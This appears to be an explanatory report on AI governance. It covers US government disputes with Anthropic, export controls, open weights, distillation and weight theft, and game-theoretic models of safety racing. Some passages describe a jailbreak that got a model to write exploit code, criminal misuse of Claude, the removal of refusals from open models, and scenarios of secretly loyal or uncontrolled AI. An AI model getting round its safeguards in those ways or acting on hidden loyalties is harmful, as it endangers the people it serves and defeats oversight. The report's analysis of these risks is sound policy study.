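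But the judges disagreed about the danger too. Much of Lin's reasoning was about models the Pentagon already had, which Anthropic cannot sabotage, while Katsas was considering how Anthropic might design Claude. Developers replace their models every few months, so a customer with full control of the current model still depends on what the developer decides to train next. The Pentagon depends on every developer in this way, and it could have ended its dependence on Anthropic by buying elsewhere. The evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic is stronger than the evidence that it feared sabotage.

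The administration was divided over whether to trust Anthropic. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Three weeks later the Pentagon won its case by arguing that Anthropic could not be trusted. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

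### The June 2026 export controls

Lutnick's conflict with Anthropic was shorter. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend software against hackers.

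Researchers at Amazon then reported a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration thought Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, use either model. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026),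 a Reuters report published by Dawn, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

This was a new use of export law. Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company that particular exports need a licence without first publishing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. BIS had also said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

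In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for his technical evidence. They also asked whether other available models had the same abilities, and whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before he acted.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody can build a model that resists every jailbreak. Its later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), supported the first point. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which no American order could have withdrawn. Every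 model Anthropic tested could also write the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities.

If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from foreign spies. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. The government could still reasonably worry about the next jailbreak, because this one surfaced within three days of release and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

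Lutnick retreated in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had undertaken to:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models;
- tell the government about malicious activity.

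Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. He did not define what would count as a breach or provide for an appeal.

Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and compute for joint research, and help write a common industry standard. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

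According to Anthropic, government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the main result of the 18 days was probably that the government gained more say over future releases.

### Testing before release

The government already had a gentler way to influence releases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before public release. Developers give government experts early access to a model, and the experts measure what it can do and try to break its safeguards. The developer can then fix the problems they find. Anthropic has worked with the government on such tests for about two years, and in May 2026 the government made further testing agreements with developers.

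On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order that built on this voluntary approach. According to Spencer Fane, it provides for up to 30 days of government access before a release and rules out any mandatory licence for AI models. It also gave officials 60 days to design classified tests that determine which models count as "covered frontier models".

But after 12 June, developers had good reason to doubt that cooperation was optional. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release.

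The government has not published the framework that was due in August. Some secrecy makes sense, because a public list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and might also help criminals. But smaller companies have complained about the framework, and secrecy hurts them most. Anthropic and OpenAI can ask officials what to expect, while a start-up may not know whether its next model is covered. Delay also uses up a larger share of a small company's money. A start-up with $30 million in the bank and costs of $3 million a month would spend a tenth of its money during a 30-day wait.

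### Who governs the companies

Government testers advise, but the developer usually still decides whether to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted unusual structures meant to keep these decisions from depending only on profit. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes Anthropic's structure, which the company disclosed when it filed to go public in October. The table compares it with OpenAI's structure after its October 2025 reorganisation and with Meta's, which is common among technology companies still run by their founders.

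| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board? | A trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects the majority | A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all directors and can remove them | Shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of votes |
| Who else has power? | Seven founders share control of 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else | Microsoft and other investors own most of the shares | Nobody can outvote Zuckerberg |
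| Main weakness | An amendment could weaken the trust | When the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on both boards | No independent body can overrule the founder |

All three structures protect the company from its outside shareholders. Anthropic's founders would win a vote by 50.1 per cent to 49.9 even if every other shareholder voted against them.

But investors and staff can also threaten to leave. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, as it had the right to do. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote, but nearly all the employees then threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Anthropic's suppliers could put similar pressure on it.

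On paper, Anthropic's trust looks like the strongest check on founders, because it can replace most of the board even if all seven founders object. Nobody knows whether it would use that power. Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands himself, so that dispute did not test whether the trust would have stopped him from giving in. The OpenAI Foundation can also dismiss the company's directors, but people who sit on both boards would be deciding on their own dismissal. At Meta, Zuckerberg is free to keep or break a promise that investors dislike.

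None of these structures can stop a government. Lutnick's order bound Anthropic within hours, and would have done so no matter who controlled the board. A company's structure can affect whether its leaders comply quietly or go to court, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, but if they go to court, judges decide the outcome.

### The case for state control and the case against

Supporters of state control start from accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that a supplier the military relies on should not keep control over lawful military uses. The majority in Washington took a similar view, that the president and the defence secretary should balance such risks.

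A second argument, which applies to civilian uses, is that companies may release a dangerous model too early because the harm would fall largely on others. The state can act for the people who would be harmed, and it may know about threats that the companies do not. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

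Opponents can point to how the government used its powers in 2026. Lutnick could decide, organisation by organisation and without published criteria, who received the world's most capable hacking model. Lin found that Hegseth used a law against sabotage to punish a critic. A company that fears such treatment may keep quiet about risks or drop its limits. Foreign customers can also object that they lost Fable 5 overnight because of a decision in which they had no say. Such dependence makes other governments want sovereign AI.

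The most serious objection is that state control could concentrate power, an argument Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and soldiers or officials who refuse can stop an illegal seizure of power. If AI systems did that work, a small group might need hardly anyone's cooperation. A government that could make companies remove a model's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would come closer to not needing that cooperation. Restricting the government to "all lawful uses" offers little protection if the same government interprets the law in secret.

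This objection also applies to private control. Davidson and colleagues also worry that company leaders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and then sell it to the government. Leaving every decision to a few founders would still concentrate power.

The case for letting a government block a model is much stronger than the case for letting it compel a company to supply one. A wrongful block does harm through delay, and a court can reverse it. But if a government wrongly compels a company to supply an unrestricted model, it may use the model against the people and institutions that would otherwise hold the government to account. A blocking power can also be abused, as when officials favour one company over another, so it needs published criteria and a quick appeal, neither of which was available to Anthropic in June.

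## How do rivals and non-state actors obtain models they did not build?

Most people who want someone else's model download one with open weights or pay to use one. A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, a method called *distillation*. Hackers and spies can try to steal the weights, and employees can leak them or take research secrets to a new employer. So far, open weights and distillation have probably spread far more capability than theft has.

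| Route | What the taker gets | What the taker still needs | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | The whole model, to run or retrain | Chips to run it and some engineering skill | Control over its use, and some customers |
| Paying for access | Answers, until the developer closes the account | Almost nothing | Little, unless the customer misuses the model |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | A good model of its own, chips and skilled researchers | Part of its lead |
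| Stealing weights | The whole model | Expert hackers or spies, then chips to run it | Its lead, and control over safeguards |
| Insiders | Methods, code or weights | Researchers and compute to make use of them | Part or all of its lead, perhaps without knowing it |

### Downloading open weights

GLM-5.3, the model that Epoch AI's researchers used against Firefox, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At half a byte each, the weights take up 160 gigabytes and fit in the memory of two Nvidia H200 chips, which a small company can rent by the hour. Kimi K3 needs about nine times as much memory.

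How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI estimated the average lag in general capability at about three months in October 2025 and now estimates it at four. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, so the longer lag is probably closer to what users would notice.

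The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that open models might not match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close on at least one test. It took full control of a program in 4 per cent of attempts, against 6 per cent for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2, according to Anthropic results quoted by Willison (2026). GLM-5.3 is still well behind on Epoch AI's broader measure of hacking ability.

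Publishing weights can be good business for a company that is short of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of compute, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Suppose Moonshot can serve 100,000 subscribers but 300,000 people want K3. If it keeps the weights secret, the other 200,000 go to competitors such as OpenAI. If it publishes the weights, companies with spare chips can serve those people. Moonshot may earn nothing from these users, but neither does OpenAI, and more programmers learn to build on Kimi.

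Releasing open models becomes less attractive to a company that has enough chips and a model worth paying for. Alibaba and Meta built their reputations in AI partly on open models, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the companies' own services.

### Paying for access, or stealing it

Criminals use commercial models too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, using Claude in their attacks. In one attack they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for three weeks to attack other organisations. In a separate case, a Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating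 apps and chat with at least 25,000 users in two weeks.

Anthropic found these cases because the criminals were using its computers, and it closed their accounts. Nobody can do that when a criminal runs an open model on their own machine. WormGPT, a tool sold to criminals in 2023, reportedly ran on an open model from the volunteer group EleutherAI. Such cases are hard to document, so the published record probably understates criminal use of open models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market in access to them, like the existing one in malware.

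### Distillation

To distil a model, researchers send it many questions, save its answers and train their own model to give similar ones. They especially want the reasoning that led to each answer, because a model learns more from the steps than from the result. The Jamestown Foundation notes that reasoning is also among the most expensive abilities to develop. Distillation is an ordinary method. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is over companies secretly distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

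In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and given these minimum counts for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
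| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu), maker of the GLM models | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. One Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, unknowingly sent surveillance data on a person in Chengdu to an American company this way.

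Distillation is cheap compared with frontier research. If Alibaba's 151 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens, at $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $7.6 million, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter.

On 8 September, three US security agencies made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not replied when TechInformed reported the story. Four of those named in September did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), published by ABC News.

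China's commerce ministry has replied on the companies' behalf. In the summer it said there was no evidence for the accusations, pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and said many American companies distil Chinese models (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). After the agencies' warning, it called distillation a normal practice and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

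The short interval is a weak defence, because distillation can be fast. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the account records behind its claims, and it would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. But OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The campaigns very probably happened, but it is much less certain how much they improved the Chinese models.

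A lab that distils American models can also train its own model through practice. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise hacking in controlled environments and says the model then beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, which might be true of a company that only imitated.

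### Stolen weights and insiders

In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the most capable attacker a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. most operations by the leading state hackers;
5. those states' highest-priority operations.

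Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct methods of attack. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave a data centre. If a thief could send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 16 days.

Developers do not publicly state which RAND security level they meet, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. They do describe their aims. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard should stop criminal groups but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is roughly level 3 without protection against the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities but does not claim that the company has reached them.

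In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not produce enough security. A developer bears the full burden of protecting its model, including slower work for its researchers, but the theft of a model mostly harms other people.

The best-known leaks of model weights came from people with legitimate access. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In 2024 Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. *The New York Times* reported that a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models.

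Insiders can also take methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that methods are harder to guard than weights because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass them on. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A thief of such files still has to build the chips or train the model, but can skip many failed experiments.

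### What non-state actors can do

Almost no non-state actors outside the large companies can train a frontier model, mainly because they lack the compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, both released in 2025. A university with 1,000 H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would need about five years to train GPT-5 and 40 years to train Grok 4. It could train Kimi K2.5 in five and a half months, but few universities have 1,000 such chips, and the many experiments before the final run also need compute.

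These groups want different things from the models they obtain. Start-ups want customers, and many adapt an open model to one kind of work because they can't afford to train their own. The Chinese commerce ministry says nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut them off from Chinese open models. Universities and charities mostly want knowledge that others can check. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data and code of its OLMo models as well as their weights, but the models are far from the frontier. Volunteer open-source groups compress models so they run on cheaper machines, and some alter models so they no longer refuse requests.

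Criminals want money and need a model only while an attack lasts. Armed groups want propaganda, recruits and perhaps help with weapons. Supporters of Islamic State have already made videos with AI-generated newsreaders. An armed group could hardly hide a large data centre, but it could run a small open model on a few computers.

Non-state actors all affect the competition between developers. Start-ups and volunteers make an open model more useful at no cost to its developer. Criminals supply stolen payment cards and API keys to the resellers that Anthropic says Chinese companies use to reach Claude. A serious attack using any company's model could lead to tighter rules for all developers.

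### Should developers publish weights?

Supporters of open weights point out that users can keep their data private and adapt the model, and that no company or government can take it away. The foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 could have kept using an open model. Published weights also let outside researchers study how a model works internally, and they make it harder for a few companies or one government to control AI.

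The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month later, it cannot add a filter or ban a user. AISI's testers found that the safeguards on recent open models barely hindered them. Open weights also reduce the time the leading developer stays ahead, which is bad if it would have spent that time on safety but good if it would have used it to dominate others.

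For most models, the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, since their abilities are already widely available. The case for publishing is much weaker when a model is unusually good at attacking computers. Z.ai partly accepted this, and published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of tests with selected security partners. Two weeks is short, given what the model could do to Firefox in October. A longer delay would give defenders more time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws, but only if they can get access to those models.

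### How copying changes a leader's choices

Faster copying makes a frontier model a worse investment. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model that will sell for 12 months. The model earns $1 billion a month until rivals match it and $0.2 billion a month afterwards. If rivals take seven months to match it, the model earns $8 billion, a profit of $3 billion. If they take three months, it earns $4.8 billion and the developer loses $0.2 billion.

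Copying can also increase what a developer gains by replacing its current model. Suppose a new model would earn $1.2 billion a month. If the old one earns $1 billion a month, replacing it adds only $0.2 billion. If rivals have copied the old one and it earns just $0.2 billion, replacing it adds $1 billion. A leading developer that expects copying may therefore have less money to invest but more reason to release its next model quickly.

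A developer may also keep its best model out of rivals' reach, because they can distil only a model they can query. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which is restricted. A developer that keeps a model entirely internal can use it to speed up its own research, but it earns no revenue from customers and must still pay for compute.

Developers therefore look for ways to sell a model without making it easy to copy. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic asks users whose activity looks suspicious to prove their identity. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One developer's defences can push distillers towards a competitor. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder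 for honest customers and outside researchers to check how the model reached its answer. None of these measures protects the model's weights from theft, so a developer that withholds its best model still needs security good enough to keep out spies.

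## Why might competing developers spend less on safety than they want to?

Competing developers may spend less on safety than they want to because a careful developer can lose to a careless one. A company that would take every precaution if it were alone may drop some to stay ahead of a close rival. Researchers have studied how much safety developers might give up by using *static models*, in which each side chooses once and nobody can react afterwards.

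*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons that companies hurry: they compete with each other, they value early profits more than late ones, and they ignore some of the danger that their speed creates for others. Only competition makes companies take risks that they would all pay to avoid.

### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

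A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, gives two reasons why their enmity may be below 1. Developing transformative AI first may not be worth much more than developing it second, and a disaster could damage the economy that every company depends on.

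Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them Δ. With no rival, the leader would choose complete safety. With one, it has to work out when the follower would try to overtake it:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, since it has to make up for its lower capability by taking more risk.
2. Winning that way gives the follower just under *s* − Δ on average.
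3. Letting the leader win gives the follower (1 − *e*) × *s*.
4. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking if *s* − Δ is at most (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. It chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better for the follower than the 0.24 it would get by conceding. When the leader chooses 0.5, the follower would have to go down to 0.2 to win, and it would get 0.2 by conceding. If enmity rises to 1, the follower gets nothing by conceding, so the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which carries a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

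At enmity 0.6, this leaves both teams worse off. The leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.2. If the follower could make a binding agreement not to overtake, the leader would choose complete safety, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.4. At enmity 1, the follower gets nothing if the leader wins, even safely, so it has no reason to make such an agreement.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

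Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Precautions can change a team's score by at most 1, so capability matters more when µ is high. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
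|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 1, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **µ = 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **µ = 4, enmity 1** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **µ = 1, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that may already be ahead has less reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ rises. When teams also know each other's capabilities, a strong leader takes risks too if a rival is close behind, and close contests are more common than contests in which every team is weak. At low enmity, the order of safety can reverse, as in the last row, because a team that can see it is far behind gives up.

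Those results depend on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that a higher score only improves a state's chances. They call the strength of the score's effect *decisiveness*. At a decisiveness of 1, a state that leads by 0.3 in the final score wins 57 per cent of the time, and at 6 it wins 86 per cent of the time. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety improves a state's chances only slightly, and states mostly don't do it. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6.

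Secrecy can also make a state race to catch up with a rival that isn't ahead. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it is weak evidence for the model, but it does show that hiding capabilities can be dangerous.

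### Do more competitors make it worse?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams to the race usually increases the danger. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team suffers from its own lower safety only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five, so it has less reason to be careful when there are more teams. With µ (the importance of capability relative to safety in winning) at 1 and enmity at 0.6, safety falls from 0.83 with two teams to 0.33 with five. If all capabilities are public, extra teams increase the danger by shrinking the average gap between the top two. More teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because there is more likely to be at least one team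 strong enough to win without taking risks.

In this model, each added team also brings its own abilities to the industry. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead keep total resources fixed and divide them among more companies. They find that each company then puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the industry moves faster and the AI it builds is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Splitting one large developer into several would therefore raise that risk, even with no new money or chips.

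They also find that above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though building the AI now has a negative expected value. In an invented example, a safe AI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −200 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. Building the AI is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. But if a rival will build it anyway, a company that stays out expects −80, while one that joins with an even chance of winning expects −50. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain how some executives can sincerely warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep building.

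Polborn (2025), one of these economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* finds that the danger is greatest with two competitors and falls as more join. In one of his examples, the value of winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, but a small technical advantage nearly decides the contest. His formula gives a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe with two competitors, 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten.

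The disagreement comes from different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can, so a team with little chance of winning has little to fear from its own carelessness. Polborn assumes that the most reckless competitor can destroy everyone even if it loses. Each company then faces the full danger of taking more risk than the others, while extra rivals make it less likely that taking more risk will lead to a win. Polborn's assumption fits a model that escapes human control during development, while Armstrong's fits better if only the most capable AI could do such harm. Both dangers probably exist, so the number of companies alone is a poor guide to the risk.

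### Cheaper compute

Safety research uses compute too, so cheaper compute could in principle improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The effect of cheaper compute depends mostly on how quickly safety gets harder to achieve as a model improves. In the paper's main example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. If each 1 per cent of extra performance takes about 2 per cent off the odds of avoiding disaster, doubling both kinds of spending lowers those odds by 29 per cent. If it takes off only 0.5 per cent, the same doubling raises them by 19 per cent. A higher compute price therefore makes identical companies safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

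Subsidies can also backfire. A very large subsidy to one company improves safety because its rivals can no longer compete, which leaves it free to be careful, but a small subsidy may just speed up the contest. Even subsidizing the company that most fears a disaster can reduce safety, because its less worried rival takes less care in order to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them in general. The results could help a cloud company decide which developer gets cheap chips if someone could measure how quickly safety becomes harder to achieve.

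### Where the assumptions fail

Anthropic and OpenAI are tied at the top of a public capabilities index. The formula Δ/*e* gives a safety level of zero when the lead is zero, yet both companies keep filters that lower their benchmark scores. At least one assumption of the simple model must therefore be wrong for today's AI.

The most likely reason is that only the winner gets a prize. If second place is worth 90 per cent as much as first, enmity (the share of the prize lost by coming second) is 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that latecomers often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the pioneer's research and know more about what customers want. But nobody knows whether this would still be true of AI that can improve itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*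 (2026) therefore lets the winner's advantage range from nothing to winner-takes-all in its model of rival states.

Safety work also doesn't always slow developers down. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe. Likewise, preventing a coding agent from deleting its customer's files makes it both safer and easier to sell. Precautions against rare or distant harms do much less to help sales. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon delays its release and gives most customers nothing they would pay for.

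Companies can also revise their choices over time. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release a product now or test it first. A release reveals whether the technology is safe, and the company can withdraw it if not. If being first brings a large enough share of the market, both may release too early. But they may also release too late, because each would rather let the other find out whether the technology is dangerous. Withdrawing a product limits the harm from a bad chatbot, but not from published model weights. Developers can also retaliate later against a rival that neglects safety.

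### When markets and law reward safety

The simple model has no customers, courts or regulators. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe how these normally give companies reasons to make their products safe. Customers avoid or pay less for products they believe are unsafe, people who are harmed can sue, and regulators can fine a company or keep its product off the market. Drug companies also gain a great deal from being first, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is mainly because law and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them.

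A penalty for causing a disaster would raise safety in the two-team example. The lead is again 0.3 and enmity 0.6, but a team that causes a disaster loses a further 1, as much as the prize is worth. If the leader chooses complete safety, the follower can win only with a safety level just under 0.7. Competing then gives the follower an expected value just under 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, which is no better than the 0.4 it gets by conceding. The leader can therefore choose complete safety, rather than the 0.5 it would choose without the penalty. Even if the two teams were exactly tied, their safety would be about 0.63 instead of zero. If a team that caused a disaster escaped the penalty half the time, the safety of a leader with a 0.3 lead would be 0.86.

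A penalty deters a company only if the company expects to be caught. In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), companies share the market in proportion to their speed, and a careless company earns nothing if it is caught. If carelessness makes one of two companies 50 per cent faster, that company gets 60 per cent of the market instead of half, so carelessness raises its expected earnings when the chance of being caught is below one in six. This calculation leaves out any final prize, which would make carelessness more tempting.

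A company that was liable for all the harm it did, but received only part of the benefit, would be too cautious. According to Choi and colleagues, a company without rivals releases its product at the right time if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If it earns $1 of profit for every $2 of benefit to its customers, it should pay for a third of the harm. When the company has a rival, this level of liability is not enough, because each company still gains by releasing first. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for regulating releases directly when the advantage of being first is large.

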